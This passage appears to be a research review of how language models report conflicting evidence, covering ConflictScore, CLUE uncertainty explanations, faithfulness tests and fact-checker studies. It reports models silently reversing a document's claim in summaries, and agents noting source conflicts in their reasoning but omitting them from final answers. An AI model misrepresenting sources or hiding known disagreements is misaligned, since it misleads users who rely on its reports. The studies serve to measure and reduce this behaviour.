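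When one to three irrelevant passages were mixed in with the conflicting evidence, ChatGPT chose "Uncertain" in 2.0% to 4.3% of cases and Llama2-7B in less than 0.5%. When ChatGPT had only irrelevant passages, it chose "Uncertain" in 72% to 84% of cases, so it apparently treated missing evidence as a reason for doubt, but not conflicting evidence. Firm knowledge doesn't explain ChatGPT's low rate well. If ChatGPT had been relying on what it remembered, it would have chosen its original answer nearly every time, but it chose that answer about 46% of the time and the rival about 50%.

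Other models tended to keep their original answers. When GPT-4 chose one of the conflicting answers, it kept its original one 65% of the time with one passage supporting each answer and 75% of the time with two. Llama2-7B, however, mostly followed whichever passage came last.

These models are old, but newer ones behave similarly. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested gave little probability to "Can't be answered" when two tables disagreed and neither had a source. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) hides two conflicting answers in a longer text and asks models for a name. With texts of about 1,000 words, the models gave a single answer to almost every query without mentioning the alternative.

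The prompt partly caused this, because it instructed the models to answer with only the full name. When the researchers removed that instruction in some settings, the models reported more of the contradictions but still missed a large majority. A format instruction can therefore suppress reports of disagreement, but most of the omissions had another cause.

### How often do models hedge without being asked?

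*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, hedge when given no documents. This provides a baseline for interpreting hedges in answers based on conflicting documents. The researchers asked the models 142 factual questions and told them to answer accurately and concisely. Two of the researchers then coded the answers, counting phrases such as "I think" and "might" as hedges.

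The models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without a hedge. But three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge, so hedging only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). The share of wrong answers without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

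The study may understate how much doubt the models express. Its coding scheme put "likely" and "generally" in the same category as plain statements, and an instruction to be concise discourages caveats.

Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 34% of these cases. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the full questions. Yet they hedged in 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to full ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models stated an assumption about the missing detail or pointed out that it was missing in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions.

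So the models mostly answered an ambiguous question as if it had one meaning. This experiment did not test whether they would hedge more after reading documents that support different answers.

### How ConflictScore works

Counting hedges also doesn't show whether an answer acknowledges a particular disagreement. Liu and colleagues' measure, ConflictScore, instead compares an answer with each of its documents in three steps.

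1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The model compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
3. A formula combines the labels into two scores.

The count score is the share of claims on which the documents conflict:

count score = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document ÷ all claims

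The ratio score also reflects how the documents divide:

ratio score = average over all claims of [contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)]

Lower is better for both. Suppose an answer makes three claims and has four relevant documents.

| Claim | Supporting documents | Contradicting documents | Conflict? | Share contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
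| Second | 3 | 1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |

Two of the three claims have conflicting evidence, so the count score is 0.67. The ratio score is 0.25, the average of 0.50, 0.25 and 0. FActScore, an older measure, would give this answer a perfect score because it treats the documents as a single source and counts a claim as supported if any of them supports it.

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model answered that IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system, is not fundamentally more secure than IPv4. One document supported this claim and five contradicted it, so the count score was 1 and the ratio score was 0.83. After receiving this result, the model wrote that IPv6 is often described as having security advantages, but also mentioned the risk raised by the one document that had supported its first answer.

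Either score can improve without the answer getting better. If all four documents contradicted the first claim in the table, the answer would be worse, but its count score would improve from 0.67 to 0.33 because the documents would no longer conflict with one another on that claim. The ratio score would correctly worsen, from 0.25 to 0.42. Padding the answer with three background facts that every document supports would improve both scores by halving them, but the answer would be no more open about the disagreement.

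### Can the labelling step be trusted?

Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench to test the second step. It contains 2,293 claims, each with documents, and the documents conflict in 1,280 cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash classified 93.5% of cases correctly. It found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in about 2% of the cases without one. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were almost as accurate, at about 93%.

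The low rate of false alarms comes largely from easy cases. In 934 of the 1,013 cases without a conflict, the claim came with one supporting document and two random documents about other questions, so the model only had to recognise that those two were irrelevant. The other 79 cases came from ConflictingQA, Wan and colleagues' collection of contested questions and web pages. In these cases, Gemini wrongly reported a conflict 16% of the time and Haiku 29%.

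Most of the 50 apparent errors in the audit came from faulty labels or self-contradictory documents, and only 11 were plain errors by the model. Six of these were faulty inferences, such as accepting a garbled passage that placed Brownsea Island "in Christine Ohuruogu" (an athlete) as evidence that the island is in Poole Harbour. In the other five, the model confused different people or things, such as Thomas Douglas and Thomas Monteath Douglas. The audit covered about a third of all apparent errors, so if the sample is representative, the model's real error rate on this dataset may be well below 7%. But the audit could not reveal cases in which the model and the dataset made the same mistake.

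### An honest report can get a bad score

The score also depends on how the first step divides the answer into claims, so accurate labels don't guarantee a sensible score. For example, an answer could report both of the opposing web pages on vaping: "Some sources link vaping to lung disease, while others call it harmless." If the first step keeps this sentence as a single claim, each page supports part of it. Partial support counts as support, so the answer gets a perfect score of 0.

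But the first step might split the sentence into "One page links vaping to lung disease" and "Another page calls vaping harmless". Each page may then count as supporting one claim and contradicting the other. The count score would then be 1 and the ratio score 0.5, the same as for the unqualified answer "Vaping is harmful". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that statements of the form "A reports X; B reports Y" can count against a report that reads as balanced overall.

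Counting partial support as support can also hide a conflict. For example, if the first step leaves an answer's statement that "vaping is popular and harmful" as one claim, a page that says vaping is popular but not harmful could count as supporting it.

Liu and colleagues compared this rule with a stricter one on 100 examples from ConflictBench. Accuracy was 92% when partial support counted and 93% when it didn't, and both versions found the same share of conflicts. However, many ConflictBench claims are short, such as that infinite scrolling is a good web design technique. The choice of rule matters more for long, qualified sentences like those in a careful answer.

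### A hundred reports with three prompts

Liu and colleagues then used ConflictScore to test whether instructions make models more open about conflicts. They took 100 ConflictingQA questions with conflicting documents and asked models for a three-paragraph report on each question's main subject. For the question of whether infinite scrolling is good web design, the report would be about infinite scrolling.

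The plain prompt did not mention disagreement. The balanced prompt told the model to hedge, consider all perspectives and acknowledge potential conflicts. The detailed prompt added rules on when to hedge, suggested wording such as "some sources suggest", and told the model to attribute information to particular documents. The table gives the count score, with the ratio score in brackets.

| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed prompt |
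|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 (0.146) | 0.504 (0.142) | 0.502 (0.141) |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 (0.152) | 0.510 (0.145) | 0.512 (0.146) |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 (0.171) | 0.520 (0.164) | 0.558 (0.185) |

About half of the claims had documents on both sides, whatever the prompt. No instruction lowered the count score by more than two points, and the detailed prompt raised Qwen's. The ratio scores were much lower than the count scores, so the models mostly made claims that most of the relevant documents supported. When the evidence conflicted, at most about a third of the relevant documents, on average, contradicted the claim.

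Liu and colleagues tentatively conclude that prompting alone has limited effect. But the small changes have at least two possible explanations. The models may not have followed the instructions, or they may have followed them, in which case the detailed prompt would have produced the kind of attributed statements that ConflictScore can penalise. Liu and colleagues suggest the second explanation as a reason why stronger instructions did not reliably help.

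The scores cannot separate these explanations, and they do not show how many reports mentioned a disagreement. A report that covered only uncontroversial background would score better than one that set out both sides in separate sentences. False alarms may also have raised all the scores, since the documents came from the part of ConflictBench where false alarms were most common. Every report used conflicting documents, so the experiment cannot show whether the models qualified their claims more than they would have with documents that agreed.

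In a direct test, people would read the reports without knowing which prompt produced them and record whether each one stated the disagreement. Reports based on agreeing documents would serve as a control. Until someone runs this test, the result shows only that prompting barely changed the share of contested claims, not that prompting fails to make models disclose conflicts.

### Telling a model where its answer conflicts with the documents

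A more specific prompt had a clearer effect. Liu and colleagues gave four models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, each with ten web pages and two possible answers. They used ConflictScore to find answers with conflicting evidence, showed the model the conflict and asked it to answer again. As a control, they instead told the models from the start to watch for contradictions, without identifying any.

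The first three columns of results give accuracy on all questions. The last two cover only the questions on which ConflictScore found a conflict.

| Model | Plain prompt | Control prompt | After conflict feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 74.0% (37 of 50) | 2.9% (5 of 171) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 37.2% (16 of 43) | 3.9% (8 of 207) |
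| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 64.1% (25 of 39) | 3.8% (7 of 182) |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 48.8% (20 of 41) | 1.6% (3 of 184) |

Feedback raised accuracy by 1.0 to 4.1 points over the plain prompt and by 0.8 to 2.2 points over the control. It corrected far more answers than it made wrong, even though the models started with many more right answers than wrong ones.

However, the control doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict feedback. Models in the feedback condition also got a second attempt, with instructions to consider the quality and recency of sources and not simply follow the majority, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the question. A fairer comparison would give every model a second attempt with the same instructions and tell only some of them about the conflict.

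Liu and colleagues argue that ConflictScore selectively targets unreliable answers, but the figures give this only limited support. For Gemini, 23% of the answers with a detected conflict were wrong, compared with 15% of all answers. For the other three models, the two error rates differed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so a detected conflict did little to show which answers were wrong. The models mostly separated wrong answers from right ones when they reconsidered them.

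TruthfulQA also measures truthfulness, not openness about disagreement, since a model that must choose one of two options can't add a caveat. Sometimes the cautious option is the correct one. When asked which university is the biggest in the country, a model switched from the University of Phoenix to "It depends on which country you are in". Feedback that made models favour such options could raise their accuracy without improving their judgement of evidence.

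In another case, a model correctly answered that it is legal to chew gum in Singapore but not to import or sell it. It changed its answer after reading again, in the feedback, that several apparently authoritative pages called chewing illegal. ConflictScore gives all documents equal weight, so its feedback doesn't indicate which source is better. As a preliminary remedy, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b assess how trustworthy the documents were before it answered again, but accuracy rose by only 0.16 points.

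### Changing what a document says

Even when a user supplies only one document, an answer can conceal a disagreement between the document and the model's beliefs by misreporting what the document says. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 940 pairs of documents written in the style of an institutional research report. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which the model would accept in one and reject in the other.

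The task was to summarise the document. Zahraei and colleagues counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if the model added a separate disclaimer. Failures included weakening "confirmed" to "claims", inserting a word such as "falsely", treating the document as fiction, refusing the task and, most seriously, reporting the opposite of the claim without saying so. The main measure is the FaithGap:

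FaithGap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees − share when it disagrees

The gap was positive for all 22 model versions tested, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with 66.7% of its summaries faithful when it disagreed. Larger models tended to have larger gaps. For example, Llama-3.1 had a gap of 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 26.1 at 70 billion. The gap was close to zero on political, historical and other subjective questions, where the models had no firm belief.

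A model can have a large gap without concealing the disagreement. On documents that raised safety concerns, Claude refused to write the summary in 46.6% of cases but silently reversed the claim in only 1.3%. Tulu-3 70B, an open model, reversed it in 46.9% of cases. A refusal at least lets the user know something is wrong, whereas a reader of the reversed summary would believe the document said the opposite.

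Tulu's developers released versions from successive stages of training, so Zahraei and colleagues could see when this behaviour arose. After training on example answers, the model summarised 90.9% of these documents faithfully and reversed 6.2%. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, only 36.3% of its summaries were faithful. The share that hedged by weakening the claim rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, so most of the added failures were of other kinds, especially silent reversal.

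Safety training explains part of the gap. When Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models without safety data, the share of faithful summaries of safety-related documents rose by 7.5 points after the second stage, but the gap across all topics fell only from 21.8 to 20.2 points. The gap roughly halved when they reversed the preferences in the second stage to reward faithful summaries of documents the model disagreed with.

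The reversals may also depend on how forcefully a document makes its claim. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation and found only two silent reversals in 4,592 responses. With a direct prompt, 37% to 46% of summaries were still unfaithful, mostly because they hedged claims the post had stated without qualification. The hedge may be reasonable, but it leaves readers unsure whether the doubt came from the post's author or the model. Reporting the claim as written and adding a separate disclaimer avoids this.

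An instruction to be faithful can rule out a better solution, which is to report a claim accurately and then add a disclaimer. Zahraei and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". It made most models more faithful but made five of fifteen less so. Gemma-3 12B had often added disclaimers to accurate reports of claims on sensitive social topics. When the prompt forbade disclaimers, its share of faithful summaries on these topics fell by 26.3 percentage points.

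### Disagreements that models have to remember

When users ask a question without supplying documents, a model can report a disagreement only if it learned about both sides in training. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 32 models, without documents or search, using 1,094 questions about obscure details on which published sources differ. For instance, some sources give Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and others as August 27. The prompt included instructions to give every value the model remembered and note that sources disagree, so the experiment measures recall, not whether models volunteer a disagreement.

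The best model, Kimi K3, gave both values for 52.4% of questions and only one for 45.3%. For the remaining 2.4%, it gave neither value or a wrong one. GPT-5.5 gave both values for 50.2% of questions and Claude Opus 4.8 for 44.2%. For 206 of the questions, no model gave both.

Some of these omissions are harmless or even correct. For a question about a video game's European release date, one source gives January 14, 2011 for Europe, while the other gives January 11 for "the west". Another question presents "active jail sentence" and "suspended sentence" as rival accounts of a court ruling, although the first source only reported the length of the sentence and didn't mention that it was suspended. An answer that gives only the more precise account may be better than one that presents both as equally credible.

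Models recalled the less common account more easily when it appeared more often in the web text that Pan and colleagues examined. When they held the number of documents for the more common account fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in documents for the less common one went with a 15-point rise in the share of answers that gave both. This is only a correlation, and the text is a rough substitute for the models' undisclosed training data. But it is consistent with the idea that models often learn one version of a fact well and the other poorly or not at all.

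Reasoning before answering helped some large models considerably, raising the share of complete answers by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol. It slightly lowered that share for two very small Qwen models. Without reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model gave both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death, August 4 and August 5, 1962. With reasoning, it gave only August 5 and added that no reputable source reports a different date.

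## Do explanations of uncertainty name the conflict that caused it?

An explanation of uncertainty can attribute a model's lower confidence to a particular conflict, rather than only report that sources disagree. Sun and colleagues developed CLUE, a method that produces such explanations for fact-checking. On their main test, CLUE does slightly better than asking a model why it is unsure, but the test never adds or removes a conflict.

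### Why fact-checkers want reasons

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about the tools they use. Several did not know how to interpret confidence scores. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. He would welcome a tool that began "I'm only 70% sure because..." and gave a reason, such as that a report came from a scientist who had often had papers retracted.

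Eight of the ten interviewees discussed the need to explain uncertainty, partly because the interviewers had begun asking about confidence scores after noticing that fact-checkers paid attention to the scores.

A fact-checker should compare how two sources got their figures if the doubt comes from a conflict between them, but call an official or an academic if it comes from missing information. The interviewees wanted to know where the uncertainty came from and how reliable the evidence was, though they did not specifically ask for a list of conflicting sources. CLUE goes further by tying the uncertainty to conflicts between passages.

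People who aren't professional fact-checkers also look for signs of reliability. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online participants to assess claims with the help of an AI system and two documents with the source names removed. Participants complained about the missing names and tried to infer reliability from the format, the language and, most often, the use of statistics.

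### How CLUE builds an explanation

CLUE starts with a claim and two passages of evidence. The model has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral.

1. CLUE measures the model's uncertainty as the entropy of its probabilities for the three verdicts.
2. It finds pairs of words or phrases that the model links across the claim and the passages.
3. A second model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
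4. The first model states its verdict and explains how these links affect its confidence.

The second step uses attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each word of its input when it processes another. Attention operates in many parallel units called heads. CLUE picks the head in the model's final layer that matters most to the verdict, and scores the link between two words by averaging the attention in both directions:

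link score = (attention from word A to word B + attention from word B to word A) ÷ 2

CLUE compares the claim with each passage and the passages with each other. An algorithm groups strongly linked words, and neighbouring words in a group form a phrase.

The fourth step has two versions. The prompting version gives the model the three strongest links, their labels and three worked examples. The steering version uses the same prompt but also changes the model's attention while it writes. In 100 selected heads, it cuts attention to every word outside the links to 1% of its original value, then rescales the total to 100%. If the linked words received 20% of a head's attention before, they now receive about 96%. Sun and colleagues selected the heads by switching off each one in turn on 300 cases and measuring how much the entropy changed.

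On the researchers' hardware, a plain explanation took 15 seconds, and CLUE added about two more. However, CLUE needs access to the model's attention and raw scores, which commercial providers generally don't offer.

### What the method assumes

CLUE selects the links by their importance to the verdict, but a phrase can be important to the verdict without adding to the model's uncertainty. GPT-4o labels each link, and its labels may not reflect how the model being explained processed the texts. When Qwen2.5-14B replaced GPT-4o and labelled the links for its own explanations, their faithfulness scores fell slightly.

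The model also gets links to discuss even when no conflict made it uncertain. The prompt contains the claim, the passages and the labelled links, but not the entropy, so the request is the same whether the model is nearly certain or split between two verdicts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty can have other causes that CLUE does not cover, such as insufficient evidence or a clash with what the model learned in training. In those cases, the model may still attribute its uncertainty to the links in the prompt.

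An explanation that Warren and colleagues produced with CLUE and lightly edited for the 2026 experiment misdescribed part of a document. The claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it, and the system judged it false with 31% certainty. The first document denied that a professor had said this, and the explanation correctly described the denial as contradicting the claim. It also described a fragment of the same sentence, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as agreeing with the claim and lowering the system's certainty, but that fragment is part of the statement the document rejects.

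Both documents count against the claim, but the explanation never mentions the second. A reader who relied on the explanation would look for a disagreement that isn't there. The explanation could still be faithful, since the model may have misread the fragment, and an accurate account of that misreading could look like an error in the explanation.

Sun and colleagues checked 150 links from 50 health cases by hand. In 35 of the links, at least one phrase was incomplete or too vague, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 129 of the 150 links correctly (86%). In 12 of its 21 errors, it marked an agreement as unrelated, typically when one phrase was incomplete. Thirteen of the links that CLUE mislabelled appeared in the final explanations, so up to 13 of the 50 explanations discussed a mislabelled link.

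### Testing explanations by inserting words

To measure faithfulness, Sun and colleagues adapted an earlier test for explanations of verdicts. Their version, Entropy-CCT (correlational counterfactual test), inserts a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, and runs the model again. If the new word changes the model's uncertainty, a faithful explanation should mention it. For example, if inserting "rarely" into "vape pens raise the risk of serious illness" makes the model much less sure of its verdict, the explanation should include the word "rarely".

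The test uses the size of the change and ignores its direction:

change = |entropy before − entropy after|

The score is the correlation between this change and whether the explanation mentions the word:

Entropy-CCT = (M₁ − M₀) ÷ SD × √(p × (1 − p))

M₁ is the average change for words that the explanations mention, M₀ is the average for words they leave out, SD is the standard deviation of all the changes, and p is the share of words mentioned.

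Suppose a researcher makes 100 insertions and the explanations mention 40 of the inserted words. The average change is 0.20 for those 40 and 0.10 for the other 60, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The score is (0.20 − 0.10) ÷ 0.15 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.33. A score of 0 means influential words are no more likely to be mentioned than others, and a negative score means they are less likely to be.

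The researchers used 600 cases from each of two datasets, HealthVer and DRUID. HealthVer pairs health claims with short extracts from scientific abstracts. DRUID pairs claims from fact-checking websites with passages from various online sources, including long news articles. In every case, the researchers tried three words at each of four places, making 7,200 insertions per dataset.

They tested three open-weight models with 9 to 14 billion parameters. For comparison, they asked each model in a plain prompt to find the most influential links itself and explain how those links affected its confidence.

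| Dataset and model | Plain prompt | CLUE, prompting | CLUE, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthVer, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| HealthVer, OLMo-2-13B | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| HealthVer, Gemma-2-9B | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| DRUID, Qwen2.5-14B | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| DRUID, OLMo-2-13B | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| DRUID, Gemma-2-9B | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

With the plain prompt, every score was negative, so the models tended to mention words that had less effect on their uncertainty. CLUE removed this tendency in every case, but its scores on HealthVer were close to zero, especially for the prompting version.

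The steering version scored significantly above zero at the 1% level in four of the six tests, and the prompting version in two. These calculations treat the 7,200 insertions as independent, although each case contributed 12. If the insertions carried only as much information as 3,600 independent ones, the p-value for Qwen's score of 0.033 on HealthVer would rise from 0.005 to about 0.05. The three DRUID scores near 0.10 would remain clearly significant.

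### How much does a correlation of 0.10 mean?

A correlation of 0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variance (0.10² = 0.01). With the same spread and share of mentions as in the worked example, the average entropy change would be 0.13 for words that the explanations mention and 0.10 for the rest. A reader could not tell from a single explanation which words had made the model unsure.

Sun and colleagues interpret the scores more favourably, taking each 0.01 increase to mean that an explanation is about one percentage point more likely to name an influential word. On that reading, steering improved Qwen's explanations on DRUID by 18 points over the plain prompt. But the conversion only works if influential and non-influential words are about equally common, and mentioned and unmentioned words are too. If half of the inserted words were influential but the explanations mentioned only a tenth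 of all inserted words, the same gain would be about 11 points.

Other changes affected the score as much as CLUE did. The researchers repeated the HealthVer test with three passages per claim, and with a model trained to reason at length.

| Test on HealthVer | Plain prompt | CLUE, prompting | CLUE, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, two passages | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, three passages | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
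| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, two passages | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

CLUE still did better than the plain prompt in both new tests. But adding a third passage raised the plain prompt's score by about 0.11, while using CLUE with steering on the original test raised the score by only 0.06. The reasoning model scored 0.12 with the plain prompt and two passages, higher than any of the three main models with CLUE. Current reasoning models might give more faithful explanations without special help, but nobody has run this test on them.

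### Do the explanations use the links?

If a model ignores the links it receives, its explanation can't identify the conflict in them. Sun and colleagues therefore measured span coverage, the share of supplied links that the explanation mentions. They also measured the share of links in the explanation that CLUE had not supplied.

Among the three main models, the share of CLUE's supplied links that explanations mentioned ranged from 8% for OLMo on DRUID with prompting to 44% for Qwen on HealthVer with steering. At 44%, the average explanation mentioned about 1.3 of its three links. Between 20% and 83% of the links that explanations discussed were not among those CLUE supplied. The reasoning model mentioned more of the supplied links, 67% with steering, but 64% of the links in its explanations were its own additions.

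Span coverage counts agreements and conflicts alike, so an explanation could mention two agreements, omit the only conflict and score 67%. The results also don't separate cases where the passages conflict from cases where they agree. A matched comparison would show whether the explanations mention conflict more often when there is one.

CLUE also raised label-explanation entailment, the share of explanations from which a separate language model infers the verdict of the model being tested. With the main models, the plain prompt scored between 0.53 and 0.74, and CLUE between 0.61 and 0.85. A higher score is desirable if the explanation is supposed to justify the verdict, but less clearly so if it is supposed to explain doubt. If a model assigns 45% probability to each of "supports" and "refutes", an accurate explanation of its uncertainty should not make either verdict look like the obvious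 conclusion.

### Deleting the contrary passage

A more basic limitation of the word-insertion test is that inserting a random word leaves the conflict in place. An explanation that mentions every influential word would score well even if it never mentions that the passages disagree. Another explanation might correctly state that one study found a benefit and the other found none, but fail the test because it paraphrases the evidence and omits the inserted adjective.

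A more direct test would remove the conflict. Suppose a model reads one passage that supports a claim and one that refutes it. It gives the three verdicts probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, an entropy of about 0.95, and its explanation attributes the uncertainty to the second passage. A researcher deletes that passage and runs the model again. If the probabilities become 90%, 5% and 5%, the entropy falls to about 0.39 and the explanation was probably right. If the entropy barely changes, the uncertainty probably came from something else.

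| Original explanation | Entropy falls after deletion | Entropy stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Blames the conflict | Probably faithful | Probably unfaithful |
| Does not mention the conflict | Omits a cause of the doubt | Probably right to leave it out |

The researcher should also read the explanation that the model gives after the deletion. If it still attributes the uncertainty to conflicting evidence when the remaining evidence agrees, the model is probably using a stock phrase. But a second explanation that omits the conflict proves little, because the contrary passage is no longer in the model's input. Comparing many cases would be more informative. Faithful explanations should attribute the uncertainty to the conflict more often in the cases where deleting the passage lowers the entropy most. The Entropy-CCT formula could measure this, with the fall in entropy replacing the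 absolute change and attribution to the conflict replacing the mention of a word.

Deleting the contrary passage also shortens the input and removes everything else the passage contained. Replacing it with an irrelevant passage of similar length would help control for these changes, as would replacing it with one that agrees with the remaining evidence.

The model's own knowledge is harder to control for. If the deleted passage matched what the model learned in training, the remaining passage may now conflict with that knowledge. The model's entropy could then stay high even though the conflict between the passages was a real cause of its original uncertainty. Researchers would need to record the verdict the model gives without any evidence and analyse these cases separately.

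*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the CLUE study, describes two existing tests that delete evidence to check explanations of verdicts. Comprehensiveness measures how far a model's confidence in its verdict falls when researchers remove the words that an explanation highlights. Sufficiency measures whether the model keeps its verdict when it has only those words. Removing scattered words can leave unnatural text, which may itself affect the model's response. Deleting a whole passage largely avoids this problem.

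Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, altered the evidence given to five fact-checking systems and tested whether general attribution methods could identify which whole pieces of evidence affected the verdict. For systems suited to this kind of analysis, these methods often identified the important evidence better than the systems' own explanations did. The results concern verdicts, but researchers could apply the same approach to entropy.

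A successful deletion test would still not show that the same internal process produced both the doubt and the explanation. Sun reports an objection that changing a model's input tests only whether its outputs are consistent with one another. Showing consistency is a weaker result, but it would still be useful to a fact-checker, who mainly needs to know which passage to examine.

In the thesis's experiments on models' written reasoning, Sun found that training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness often failed to improve its results on others. A model with a better Entropy-CCT score may therefore do no better on a deletion test, which is another reason not to rely on one test.

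### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if people find it clear and convincing. Sun and colleagues tested something close to this by asking 12 people to rank explanations from Qwen2.5-14B, without knowing which method had produced them. The explanations covered 40 claims, 20 from each dataset, with three explanations per claim. Each person ranked the explanations for ten claims, so three people assessed each claim.

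The table shows how often a CLUE explanation came first and the average rank of each method, where 1 is best.

| Criterion | CLUE explanation ranked first | Plain prompt | CLUE, prompting | CLUE, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 73% | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Consistency with the evidence | 72% | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Lack of redundancy | 76% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Coverage of important points | 72% | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
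| Overall quality | 68% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that people consistently preferred CLUE, but its share of first places for overall quality was close to chance. Two of the three explanations people ranked came from CLUE, so one of them would come first about 67% of the time if people chose at random. A CLUE explanation came first 68% of the time for overall quality, about twice as often as the plain prompt's, and 76% of the time for lack of redundancy. CLUE's average ranks were also slightly better on every criterion.

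The participants also rarely agreed with one another. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). They describe the results as moderate to low, but 18 of the 20 values were 0.158 or less. With so few participants and so little agreement, the study gives only weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations.

It gives even less evidence of a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. Sun and colleagues suggest one because steering produced more faithful explanations while prompting ranked higher for overall quality, but the difference in quality was only 0.02 of a rank. Sun also writes in the thesis that people found the prompting version more helpful, but steering had a slightly better average rank for helpfulness.

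Another study in the thesis gives better evidence for a trade-off. It compared three ways of highlighting the text behind a verdict. Linked phrases, the kind CLUE uses, agreed well with the text human annotators had marked as important. But they did poorly on comprehensiveness, meaning that removing them did not lower the model's confidence as much as removing a faithful explanation should. The phrases people consider good reasons may not be the ones the model depends on.

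In the interviews by Warren and colleagues, fact-checkers disagreed about whether an explanation must reflect how the tool really worked. Three wanted explanations that they could understand and pass on to readers, even if these did not. One of the three wanted to show people the clues that suggested a video was fake, while accepting that the tool might not have used them. Others worried about explanations that strayed too far from the tool's process, and one asked whether such a tool was "hallucinating the methodology". These views may reflect different uses. Readers can check a real clue in a video for themselves, whether or not the tool used it. But someone who wants to know why a tool is only 70% sure needs the actual cause, because a convincing but false one could send them to the wrong source.

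### Do the explanations help people decide?

The 2026 experiment by Warren and colleagues tested whether explanations of uncertainty change what people do. Each participant assessed eight claims from DRUID, half of which the AI system had judged wrongly. Everyone saw the system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage, and could open two documents. One group also received explanations of the uncertainty, made with CLUE and lightly edited. Another received explanations of the verdict, and a third received none. Participants then chose whether to use the system's verdict or do more research.

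| Measure | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Average helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |
| Participants who opened every document | 55% | 57% | 83% |

Warren and colleagues expected explanations of uncertainty to make people less likely to rely on wrong verdicts. The group that received them relied on wrong verdicts least often, but it also relied on right verdicts least often. Neither the overall differences between groups nor the effect on wrong verdicts was statistically significant. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. Participants found both kinds of explanation more helpful than none, with no significant difference between the two.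 Some found the explanations of uncertainty hard to follow, and one described the AI as "very contradictory and confused" on some claims.

The experiment did not ask participants to identify the conflict, so it can't show whether the explanations helped them find it. Easy access to the documents may also have made the explanations less important. Participants could open the documents beside the claim, and 64% opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that provided links to outside pages, people followed only 10% to 28% of the links.

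People who received an explanation were less likely to read all the evidence. This saves time if the explanation points to the right passage, but it makes errors harder to notice. Some participants still caught errors in the system's reasoning by comparing the explanation with the documents.

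## Do agents that notice a conflict tell the user?

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search or a program that runs code. It may notice early on that two pages disagree, settle on one and never mention the other in its final answer, which is all that most users read. In the experiments so far, agents often gave wrong answers without mentioning a conflict, even when they had described it in their earlier reasoning.

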